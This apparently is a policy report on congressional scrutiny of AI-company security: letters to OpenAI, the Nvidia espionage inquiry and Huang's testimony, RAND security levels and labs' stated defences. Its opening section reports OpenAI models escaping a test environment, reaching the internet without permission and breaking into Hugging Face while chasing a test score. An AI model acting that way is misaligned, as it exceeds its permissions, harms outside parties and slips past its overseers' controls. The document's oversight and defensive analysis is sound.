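In July 2026, less than three months after the April letters, OpenAI disclosed a real case of what the senators had asked about in question 8. Its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No one accused China of involvement. The models were trying to do well on a test, and OpenAI did not realise its models were responsible until several days after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion.

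Officials tried several ways of getting answers. On July 31, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing in a letter that contained no questions (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). Days later, a group of state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its records (State Attorneys General, 2026). Their request carried more of a threat because they can enforce state consumer-protection and privacy laws that they thought OpenAI might have broken.

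Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led dozens of members of Congress in writing to OpenAI and to Anthropic, which had disclosed incidents of its own. Both companies replied, and the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) published the replies, so companies do sometimes answer such letters in public. But answering was easier here than it would have been in April, because the companies were explaining a publicly known past incident, whereas in April they would have had to describe defences they still relied on.

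The reply did not satisfy Casar, who listed what it had left out in a second letter to OpenAI (Casar, 2026). OpenAI had not said how many times its models had reached the internet without permission, or whether it had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests, as had been reported. Nor did it name any law-enforcement or government agency that it had told about the incident. This omission does not prove that OpenAI told nobody, but Grassley and Banks had asked about this kind of reporting in April. By Casar's account, the agents first got past OpenAI's internet barrier on May 26, the same day that Banks's website gives as the deadline for answers.

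Blumenthal and Hawley, who had written to Meta together in 2023, sent OpenAI separate letters on September 9. Blumenthal (2026) asked seven questions, with answers due by September 24. He wanted a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment. He also asked how the company had missed nearly 20,000 messages that researchers said its agents had posted on an abandoned German website, and when the committee that advises OpenAI's board on safety had learned of the breaches.

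Hawley opened an investigation as chairman of a Senate subcommittee on disaster management. He sent 16 questions and asked for a wide range of internal documents by October 1, according to Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, called on OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they need to assess its models themselves. OpenAI's spokesman referred reporters to the investigation the company had already published.

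These letters were harder to evade than the April letters because the senators could check the answers. Hugging Face had its own evidence of the attack, and outside researchers had found the messages. If someone copies a company's model weights, people outside the company may never find out, so an evasive answer about theft is much less risky.

### The dilemma of candour

A company that answered the April questions frankly and in public would help foreign intelligence services target it. They could use the number of staff with access to learn how many potential targets they have, and a list of the most sensitive roles to learn which job titles to look for on LinkedIn. Answering the second half of question 3, about what the company still needs, would amount to listing its weak points.

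If the company answers in private, though, the public has to take its word. The senators largely have to as well, because their staff cannot test a monitoring system by reading about it. Outsiders cannot tell whether secrecy is protecting a company's defences or concealing its neglect of them. The April letter asked for written responses and did not offer a confidential way to give them.

The dilemma is much harder for some questions than for others. A spy gains almost nothing from learning that a company would call the FBI within a day of a suspected theft, so the companies could safely publish most of their answers to questions 7 and 8. They could also safely publish most of their answers to question 9, and say whether the number of people with access is rising or falling without identifying them. Security is a good reason to keep detailed answers to questions 3 and 6 private, but it does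 not explain why no company has published anything.

Congress can publish a report and put some of the material in a classified annex. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China did this in November with a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese AI models. The chairmen drew on classified briefings and on briefings from three of the companies, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The public can read the findings, and members with access to the annex can examine more of the evidence. A report on how well developers guard their weights could work the same way, though the most important findings might all end up in the annex.

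Another option is to let independent experts investigate a company and report what they can. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI did this with METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. But Casar complained that the investigators got only six days of supervised access and could study only the period from June 26 to July 13. Hawley objected that OpenAI had redacted important details from its own report. He also objected that it had not given the outside investigators enough to work with (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI may have had good security reasons for some of these limits, but it was setting the terms of an investigation into itself, which made the audit less independent.

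Employees are a further check, since they can tell Congress when a company's private answer is false. Grassley's 2024 letter about OpenAI's employment agreements is therefore more relevant to espionage than it seemed at the time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 twenty House Democrats pressed OpenAI to protect whistleblowers. But employees can only correct an answer they have seen, and a company that replies to Congress in confidence may not show the reply to its own engineers.

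## What happened when Congress investigated a suspected intelligence operation at Nvidia?

Nvidia was not among the nine companies that received the April letters. Seven months later, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered questions about Chinese espionage under oath because reporters had given Congress specific questions to ask. The inquiry also covers chip smuggling and Huang's private conduct, but it is the fullest public example of Congress examining how an AI company protects itself from spies.

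### The first reports

On October 29, 2026, the New York Times reported that American officials had concluded that an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company that bought Nvidia's chips, was a Chinese intelligence asset. An asset is someone who gives a spy service information or help, usually without being one of its officers. According to a summary of the report in ChinaTechNews.com's *'Nvidia chief seen as target of China spy plot'* (2026), surveillance of the executive, a Chinese citizen, had revealed a close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Officials had reportedly briefed President Trump, who chose not to act because he was wary of disrupting Nvidia's sales and trade with China.

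Nvidia denied the report within a day, as ABC News' *Nvidia denies report that its CEO was allegedly targeted* (2026) recorded.

The government has not published the intelligence behind the allegation, and some news organisations have described the allegation more strongly than others. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) cites US officials as saying only that the executive had contact with a Chinese spy agency. That is a considerably weaker claim, since a person can have such contact without agreeing to work for the agency. Even the stronger version doesn't establish what information reached Beijing, or whether any of it was secret.

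### The letters from three House chairs

On November 5, Republican committee chairs John Moolenaar (select committee on China), Brian Mast (Foreign Affairs) and Rick Crawford (Intelligence) announced that they had written to Huang. They asked him to brief their committees behind closed doors on November 18, and to accept that date or propose another by November 11.

The letter raised Huang's dealings with the Megaspeed executive and Nvidia's "security protocols against foreign adversary espionage", according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Seek Briefing from Jensen Huang* (2026). The second topic is close to what Grassley and Banks had asked the nine AI companies in their first question.

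A request for a private briefing is one of the mildest tools Congress has, but this one was harder to ignore than the April letters because it concerned a named person and a reported event, and came from the chairs of three committees whose work clearly covered the subject. Most House chairs can also issue a subpoena alone, which Grassley could not.

Huang resigned on November 12, the day after the chairs' deadline, amid reports about his personal conduct. The chairs wrote to him again the same day, addressing him as the former chief executive. They called this their second request, so presumably they and Huang had not agreed on a date after the first.

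The chairs also wrote to Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, and Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who runs BIS, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026). This added more pressure than just inviting Huang again would have. Teter could describe what the company knew and Kessler what the government knew, so the chairs would no longer depend on Huang's account. In the same announcement, they urged Congress to pass four export-control bills.

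### The reinstatement and the government's assurance

Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, took over as interim chief executive. The board's chair, Harvey Jones, said the board "does not intend" to bring Huang back (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). On Sunday, November 22, Trump wrote on social media that he hoped the board would reinstate Huang, and it voted unanimously to do so the next day.

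In *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*, Mollman cites a Semafor report that Trump had dialled into a board meeting to argue for Huang's return. The White House communications director confirmed that the president had been "totally involved".

Nvidia announced that its board had received "input from senior levels of the United States government" and was therefore confident that Huang's return posed no national security risk. The announcement named no officials and gave no reasons. Trump told CNBC that the board had asked for an assurance about the security threat, and that "we gave them assurances at least with everything we know" (Shalev, 2026, *Trump Gave Nvidia's Board The National Security 'Assurance' It Needed*). He said the attorney general had also confirmed that officials knew of nothing to suggest Huang had broken the law (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang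 reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*).

Lack of evidence of a crime is a poor test of security risk. An executive commits no crime by being a spy's target, but he may still be a risk if a foreign service has learned enough to put pressure on him. A proper assessment would cover what the executive could have seen or copied and whether anyone could use the relationship against Huang. Neither Nvidia nor Trump mentioned any such assessment by the FBI or an intelligence agency.

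The people giving and receiving the assurance also had reasons to want Huang back. Huang had negotiated a deal with Trump that would give the government 25% of certain chip sales to China. Shalev cites a Washington Post finding that Trump's accounts held between $13 million and $62 million of Nvidia stock at the end of August. Nvidia's shares rose more than 30% on news of Huang's return. The assurance could still be correct, but outsiders have little reason to rely on it.

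The board did make some changes that affect security. A new committee of independent directors, with its own lawyers, is investigating reports that a foreign intelligence service targeted Huang. Another new committee oversees export controls and national security risks. Nvidia also began looking for a chief compliance officer, who will report to a board committee. That reporting line matters because a security team that answers to the chief executive would struggle to investigate him.

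### Two days of sworn interviews

Two days after the reinstatement, *Congress Presses Ahead with Nvidia National Security Investigations* (McKenzie, 2026) reported that the House committees were continuing their investigations despite it. On December 1, Huang spent more than 11 hours with the chairs and senior Democrats of the Foreign Affairs Committee and the select committee on China. Teter spent about nine hours with them the next day.

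These were transcribed interviews, which witnesses normally attend voluntarily, but both men testified under oath. The chairs had first requested only a briefing, which would probably have left no public record. They published both interview transcripts within a week.

They also published their own summaries and lists of highlights, which cover security practice in some detail. The chairs, who were clearly unimpressed by both witnesses, chose and worded the highlights. The table below leaves out the questions about Huang's private life.

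| Security matter | What the witnesses said, by the chairs' account |
|---|---|
| Devices taken to China | Huang said the Megaspeed executive could have had access to his. Teter said Nvidia trains staff to use loaner devices in certain countries. |
| Awareness of the threat | Huang was not aware of public FBI warnings about Chinese spying. |
| Security clearance | Huang had held one at various times but could not recall its level, whether it was still active, or whether he had received the training that goes with it. |
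| Reporting contacts | Huang could not recall whether he had told the government about his relationship with the executive. |
| Keeping records | Huang routinely deletes his messages. |
| Checks on customers | Huang did not know what checks Nvidia had made on Megaspeed. Teter said its ownership and lack of revenue had raised no red flags when it became a customer. |
| Telling the government | Teter said Nvidia did not tell the government when it stopped selling to Megaspeed. |

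Huang's answer about devices is the most useful for judging Nvidia's security, and the chairs gave two versions of it. On the day of the interview, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) said that the executive had "unmonitored access" at least once to a phone and a PC holding sensitive company information. Three days later, the committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) said only that she "could have had access". Neither version alleges that she copied anything.

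Even an opportunity for spying is a problem for a security team. Companies issue loaner devices for travel because they hold little data and staff can wipe them afterwards. If Huang's own PC was in China with sensitive files on it, either Nvidia's precautions did not extend to its chief executive or he did not follow them. The April letters would not have revealed this directly, because Grassley and Banks asked about staff with privileged access, and a company could answer that fully without considering whether anyone checks what its chief executive carries abroad.

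By the committee's count, Huang said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, or roughly one such answer every two and a half minutes. The Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026) put the total at more than 200. Some of these answers are believable, since the head of a very large company may not know how many subsidiaries a customer has. It is harder to believe that he could forget whether he holds a security clearance. An oath puts less pressure on a witness who answers this way, because it is difficult to prove that somebody remembers something.

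Teter's interview contradicted Huang's testimony about when Huang learned that Megaspeed was on Nvidia's "no-sell" list. Teter had put Megaspeed on the list in 2025 after it refused to let Nvidia inspect its sites in Malaysia, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Tim Teter Transcribed Interview* (2026). He testified that he told Huang "right away" and that Huang accepted the decision. Huang had testified the day before that he learned of it "quite a bit later", as Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away'* (2026) reported. One of them is wrong, and either a faulty memory or a lie would explain it.

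The Megaspeed executive met Huang in China in May 2026 and asked him for a job at Nvidia. The job was in government relations, according to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, whose account is reported in *Nvidia lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang* (Paoletto, 2026). If the officials' suspicions about her are correct, this was an attempt to place an insider on the team that deals with Washington; otherwise, she was asking a powerful contact for work.

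Teter also told the committees that he had passed on his conversations with BIS to Megaspeed's lawyer. At the time, the Singapore authorities were investigating Megaspeed, and Teter had been asking Kessler about the case. An agency that suspects a company of diverting chips would not want it to learn what investigators are thinking, and officials take that risk when they confide in a company about one of its customers. Lawyers for business partners often share information, however, and the chairs' highlights do not include what Teter passed on.

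Mast said Teter had "absolutely" contradicted Huang. Moolenaar saw discrepancies over both Nvidia's security policies and chip smuggling, and complained that Teter too had shown "alarming cluelessness" about Chinese espionage, according to IANS's *US lawmakers say Nvidia counsel contradicted Huang after closed-door House interview* (2026). Nvidia presented the two men's testimony as consistent, saying Teter's "builds upon" Huang's.

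### The Senate hearing

Huang testified in public on December 3 before the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees BIS. The hearing lasted about three hours and was formally about export controls.

#### What Huang admitted

He acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia's chips into China. In 2025 he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He now said the diversion happened after Nvidia sold its chips to computer manufacturers, and that identifying the final users was "a real problem".

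Huang also told senators that he had learned in 2024 of a US investigation into whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Whoever is right about the no-sell list, by his own account he knew Megaspeed was under suspicion well over a year before he met its executive in May 2026. He said he had not volunteered to Nvidia's board any information about his relationships, and that directors had not asked him directly until recently. These statements are fairly credible because they reflect badly on him. They show poor judgement about security, but not that anybody was spying.

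#### What he and others denied

Huang disputed that the Megaspeed executive was a Chinese intelligence asset, PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). His denial is weak evidence, because a competent asset would have hidden the role from him. He also said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

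On the day of the hearing, a Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The statement does not cover Megaspeed or the executive. It is consistent with the original report, which described Huang as the target of an operation, not a participant. Federal authorities were still investigating the alleged operation in late November.

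#### What remained unanswered

The hearing did not settle whether the executive worked for Chinese intelligence or what she might have learned from Huang. Senators could hardly test the claim in public because the evidence is secret. Huang said that Vice President JD Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure the board, but it is still unclear who assessed the risk and how.

If officials had concluded that a foreign service was targeting Huang, they could have warned him in a defensive briefing. The chairs' highlights from his interview also do not mention one. Whether he was warned greatly affects how much blame he deserves and how much belongs to the officials who were watching.

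#### Pressure without a subpoena

Neither Huang nor Teter appears to have received a subpoena. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve its records, and Senator Pete Ricketts called for subpoenas of its directors. The only subpoena the committee authorised was for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, to be used if he fails to appear voluntarily on December 17.

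Nvidia cooperated extensively with Congress without being compelled to, but it had unusual reasons to do so. It needs government licences to sell its best chips to many buyers, and members of both parties were threatening to tighten the rules. Its chief executive's job had also just depended on an official assurance about security. An AI developer that sells mostly to American customers has less to lose by declining an invitation from Congress, and without a public scandal it would face much weaker demands.

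The release of Teter's transcript on December 7 let the public compare his account with Huang's, and Mast and Moolenaar used it to call for further investigation. Moolenaar had already said that Huang "certainly didn't tell us the whole truth" (ABC News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang 'certainly didn't tell us the whole truth,'* 2026).

### The next Congress

On December 2, while Teter was giving his interview, House Democrats promised new regulation and said they would investigate other AI companies starting in January (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). They spoke at an Oversight Committee hearing about AI agents that had broken into outside systems during tests, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face.

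They were concerned about AI agents rather than foreign spies, but the two concerns overlap. Representative Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, said that companies building models capable of such breaches "have to be responsible for securing the systems they operate". An investigation into how a developer controls its agents' access would have to examine passwords, permissions and monitoring, which also protect the developer against intruders and disloyal employees.

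Republicans at the hearing were more cautious. Eric Burlison of Missouri wanted to know where existing laws fall short before Congress wrote new ones, and he doubted that a rule that takes two or three years to develop would still fit the technology. His objections apply more to regulation than to investigation, and the Nvidia inquiry shows that Republicans will pursue an AI company when they see a threat from China.

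The Democrats' promise implies that they expect to run the House committees from January 2027. Parties usually promote their senior member on each committee, so Meeks would probably chair Foreign Affairs, and Ro Khanna would probably chair the select committee on China if the new House renews it. The senior Democrats on both committees took part in the Nvidia interviews, so the inquiry would not have to start over.

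A change of chairs would matter most for companies that have received only letters from the minority party. In February, Khanna could only ask World Liberty Financial to keep its records, but as a chair he could probably demand them. House subpoenas lapse when a Congress ends, so the new chairs would have to issue their own.

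## Which security measures would stop a foreign intelligence service, and how close are the companies?

None of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI appears to claim publicly that it could stop a determined intelligence service from stealing its model weights. In its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND judged that defending against the most capable states was "currently not possible". Companies have added defences since then, but the strongest slow research, and outsiders have verified little of what the companies say about their defences.

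### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed more than 30 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at AI companies. They listed 38 ways of stealing model weights, most of which attackers had already used against other targets. They estimated, with the experts' help, how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. Each class has a corresponding security level, which a developer reaches when it can withstand attackers of that class.

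| Level | Attackers it is meant to withstand | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Weights kept only on servers, encrypted storage, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Central storage, interfaces that resist copying, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme |
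| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, weights encrypted in use, integrity tests for staff |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence |

The number of independent layers of defence also rises, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because any one layer may have a flaw that only a state has found.

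The security level a developer needs against a foreign intelligence service depends on how much that service wants the model. SL4 is meant to stop the kind of operation that a top cyber power can run more than 100 times a year. SL5 is meant to stop the handful of operations that a state puts ahead of everything else, which might well include stealing a model that could speed up its military or AI research. RAND was more cautious about SL5, saying that such a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of these operations, whereas a system at a lower level "can likely" thwart the attacker that level is meant for.

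However, a service doesn't need its best methods, such as exploiting a secret software flaw, if it can bribe an employee. SL2 does not cover insiders at all, although RAND called them one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. A company also can't make up for a gap in one kind of defence by spending more on another, because a service could steal a forgotten copy of the weights from a poorly protected server without having to get past the other defences.

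The levels summarise expert opinion. Nobody has tested them by attacking developers at each level and counting the thefts. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but their views on the higher levels ranged from the belief that the SL3 measures would stop anyone to the belief that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The lists of measures for SL4 and SL5 are therefore more useful for finding missing defences than for certifying that a company is safe from a particular country.

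### Extending the scale

The 2024 scale covered only weights. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), added five matching levels for algorithmic secrets. A company can't lock such secrets on one server, so the main defence is compartmentalisation, in which each person learns only the parts of a method that their work requires. The experts consulted for the report thought that getting secrets through people, such as by recruiting an employee or listening to a careless one, was highly feasible even for weak attackers.

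Compartmentalisation hampers research, because good ideas often come from combining the results of different teams. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that, at the top two security levels, protecting secrets would conflict with productivity even more than protecting weights, since it could mean restricting researchers' travel and conversations. They suggest that a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its secrets only at level 2. That would be a significant concession, because the secrets include algorithmic improvements. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power that language models needed for a given performance about every eight months, so stealing a year's worth of methods would help a thief almost as much as tripling its supply of chips.

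The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to turn the top level into a standard that companies can build to. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), is designed around an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft puts the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated parts of a network that itself has no connection to the outside world. It also covers algorithmic secrets. It classes a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, but does not yet include measures specific to that threat.

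The group wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, but it doesn't expect them to work this way today. Some decisions have to come much earlier, because suitable buildings and chips take years to produce. The draft acknowledges advice from OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, among others, but that doesn't mean either company has adopted the draft.

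Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough against such an attacker. *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026), a research agenda, argues that SL5 requires measures far beyond what private firms can provide. Part of its argument is that each extra layer of security costs more than the last, while much of the benefit goes to society instead of the company. This reasoning is persuasive for SL5 but is a weaker excuse for missing SL3, whose measures also protect the company's own investment from criminals and competitors.

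### How the main measures work, and what they cost

A company can reduce the number of copies it has to defend by keeping the weights on a few dedicated servers and banning them from laptops. A leader of the SL5 Task Force said in a May 2025 talk, *Security*, that researchers' own machines still sometimes held weights. These limits hinder research little as long as everyone can reach the servers. They hinder it more if the weights must stay in one building, since developers may want to spread a large training run over several data centres.

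Most researchers need to use a model but don't need a copy of its weights. A **narrow interface** lets them send the model questions or run approved experiments through software that never releases the weights. If only a small amount of code can access the weights, security staff can check all of it.

Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with authorised access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut unnecessary or unworkable. Interfaces would also ease this disagreement if they let people who lose access still do most of their work. Researchers who study a model's internal workings would lose the most, because they often need to run experiments that nobody planned for. Under the SL5 draft, only tested and signed code could run near the weights, so an experiment that now takes an afternoon might first have to wait for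 approval.

**Limits on outbound data.** Limiting how fast data can leave makes model weights hard to steal because the files are so large. For example, sending out one terabyte would take about 13 minutes at ten gigabits per second, but about three months at one megabit per second. The slower connection could still carry around 20,000 words of text every second, which is plenty for researchers who only need to read results. If hardware enforces the limit, it holds even after an intruder has taken over the software.

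A public service is harder to limit because its answers to millions of customers give a thief much more traffic to hide in. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure; some thought it extremely useful and cheap, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive. The measure does not protect algorithmic secrets, which can fit in one message. It could also hinder training. Thiergart and colleagues would make staff carry large transfers between enclaves on encrypted drives, and they concede that this may rule out training one model across distant sites.

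**Encryption in use.** Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or a network, but a chip has to decrypt them to calculate with them. Confidential computing decrypts the weights only inside a protected part of the chip, where even an administrator who controls the rest of the server can't read them. The chip receives the key only after proving which code it is running.

The experts in 2024 overwhelmingly agreed that this measure was the right next step, though it was not ready for production. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depended on the server's main processor for part of the protection, and commercial products were not designed to withstand physical attacks on the hardware. The measure also slows computing somewhat and makes faults harder to diagnose, because honest engineers can't look inside either. Developers can't close the remaining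 gaps alone, since only chip makers can change the chips.

Under two-person approval, an engineer who needs the weights gives a reason and gets temporary access once a colleague agrees. A foreign intelligence service then has to corrupt or deceive two people instead of one. Waiting for approval slows work, especially when a training run fails at night and thousands of chips sit idle until someone wakes up. People under that pressure may start to approve requests without reading them, which would remove most of the protection without eliminating the delay.

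**Logging.** Records of who touched the weights, and when, help only if someone examines them in time. Google did not do this with Linwei Ding's uploads. Software can compare each person's activity with what is normal for their job. At SL4, RAND also wants hardware to prevent intruders from erasing the records. Companies can plant decoys, such as a fake weights file that nobody has a reason to open. Logging barely slows research, but analysts have to chase false alarms, and staff have to accept being watched.

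**Staff vetting.** Thiergart and colleagues sort employees into five tiers by what they can access. The lowest tier gets baseline checks. For the top two, the company interviews candidates and their references, and people with the most sensitive access accept intensive monitoring and restrictions that continue after they leave. Their draft describes this vetting only as an approximation of a government clearance, because a company can't search classified files to find out whether an applicant has met a foreign intelligence officer. Thorough vetting could delay a hire by months, and a sought-after researcher may take another job.

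In an **independent attack test**, the company pays outsiders to try to break in. At SL3, RAND recommends an elite team with substantial funding, access to designs and code, and permission to act as a disloyal insider. At SL4, it recommends that testers try to steal the model weights. A test takes up engineers' time but need not interrupt research unless it finds something serious. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but if the attack fails, another team that knows of different flaws might still get in.

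OpenAI has given a rare indication of how much hardening can delay development. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened and attacked its own research environments and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned run remained on hold after that. OpenAI was worried about what its models might do rather than about spies, but the defences against the two overlap.

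### How much does it help to cut the number of people with access?

Suppose, as an illustration, that a foreign service has a 0.1% chance each year of recruiting any given person with access to the weights, independently of the others. If *n* people have access, the chance that it recruits nobody in a year is 0.999ⁿ, so the chance that it recruits at least one person is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. If a theft needs two recruits, the chance of recruiting exactly one, *n* × 0.001 × 0.999ⁿ⁻¹, must also be subtracted.

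| People with access | Chance of at least one recruit | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 63% | about 26% |
| 50 | about 4.9% | about 0.12% |

Cutting access from 1,000 people to 50 makes it about 13 times less likely that a foreign intelligence service recruits at least one of them, and more than 200 times less likely that it recruits at least two. A two-person rule therefore adds much more protection in a small group than in a large one. These figures cover only recruitment, and a recruit would still have to get past the other defences to steal anything.

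The assumption of independence fails most clearly for pairs, because a recruit can point out colleagues who have debts or grudges, or introduce them to the recruiter. If every lone recruit had a one-in-ten chance of bringing in a colleague, the 0.12% would rise to about 0.6%. Resentment after redundancies could also make many employees easier to recruit at once. A service that knows about the two-person rule will look for two people from the start, perhaps a couple or close friends.

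The calculation also keeps each person's risk at 0.1% when the list shrinks, but a service that once spread its effort over 1,000 people could concentrate on the remaining 50. If that raised each person's risk to 2%, the chances would be about 64% and 26%, almost the same as before the cut.

The truth is probably somewhere in between, because most people would refuse however hard a service tried. A better reason for a short list than the arithmetic may be that a company can vet 50 people far more carefully than 1,000, notice when one of them is in trouble, and help if someone threatens that person's family.

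### What the companies say they can withstand

#### Anthropic

Anthropic has been unusually explicit about which attackers it does not defend against. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules, ties safeguards to what a model can do. Under the 2025 version, a model with sufficiently dangerous abilities had to meet a standard called ASL-3, which required Anthropic to be "highly protected against non-state attackers attempting to steal model weights". Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the first model it released under that standard, Claude Opus 4, which came out in May 2025.

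That same month, the company narrowed the standard. According to Anthropic's policy history (2026), a revised footnote excluded both sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The policy defines sophisticated insiders as people who have standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Excluding them was candid and may well have been realistic, but it means that the ASL-3 label gives no assurance of protection against a bribed or coerced engineer, which was the risk that worried Grassley and Banks.

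Anthropic's planned defences were more impressive than its stated target. In October 2024 it published a non-binding list that included temporary access to model weights with a colleague's approval, research tools that give no direct access to the weights, decoy weights, and sweeps for listening devices. It said many of the measures on the list were already in place.

Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. A rewrite in February 2026 separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, partly because Anthropic doubted that one company could meet the highest security requirements alone. RAND's judgement about SL5 supports that doubt but doesn't settle whether Anthropic could reach SL4.

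#### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with laws in California and the European Union, lists many of the right measures. They include encryption, approval by several people, rate limits on access to model parameters, staff screening and restricted outbound connections.

The framework does not specify how tight the limits are, how many people have access, or which attackers the measures should stop. A company near SL2 and a company near SL4 could both truthfully publish this list. Naming the class of attacker, at least, would reveal very little to a spy.

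#### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale to state its security target. In February 2025, it began recommending security levels for models with particular dangerous abilities (Google DeepMind, 2025). Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), released in April 2026, sets a standard of "Security Level 2+" for the risk that people misuse a model, according to an outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. This means SL2 with additional measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state.

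Google therefore aims to protect against insiders, at least those acting for themselves, but the description does not include foreign intelligence services. Setting this target also doesn't show that Google has met it, and its earlier controls were slow to catch Ding.

#### Meta and xAI

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve developers' policies, including Meta's Frontier AI Framework. The 2025 version of Meta's framework restricts the riskiest models to a small number of experts and promises protection against theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. The commercial condition gives Meta a lot of discretion, and the framework does not specify which class of attacker it covers. xAI said in its 2025 framework that its security was sufficient to stop a motivated non-state attacker.

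The published standards at Anthropic, Google and xAI don't extend to attacks by foreign intelligence services, and OpenAI and Meta don't say which attackers theirs are meant to withstand. The companies may have stronger defences than they disclose, since a public claim to withstand China's intelligence services would invite attacks and lawsuits. But nothing they have published would justify answering "yes" to the senators' question about whether they can keep such attackers out.

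### Hiring from the intelligence agencies

Companies are hiring people who know how intelligence services work. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports data that Reuters compiled from Revelio Labs, which tracks workforces. Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence functions in 2026 by mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI had hired 22, up from nine in 2025, and Nvidia had hired 16. Most salaries were between $200,000 and $500,000. The totals presumably depend on how Revelio classifies jobs, and the people hired may not all have worked for an intelligence agency.

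Some senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic previously worked in US intelligence or law enforcement. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, who used to run cybersecurity at the NSA. OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent almost 24 years at the FBI.

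*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation from November 24 that relied partly on unnamed sources. OpenAI had hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Anthropic had recruited intelligence staff to watch for risks among its own employees. Meta barred other staff from the building that housed its Superintelligence Lab, and even senior vice-presidents needed permission to visit. The physical barriers make most sense as protection for algorithmic secrets, which a visitor can overhear or read off a whiteboard.

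About a month before the Nvidia affair, the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of planting a listening device in a company conference room. According to Ma, the Justice Department alleged that he had been in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. If the allegation is true, no amount of protection for the model weights would have stopped him, and the threat isn't limited to China.

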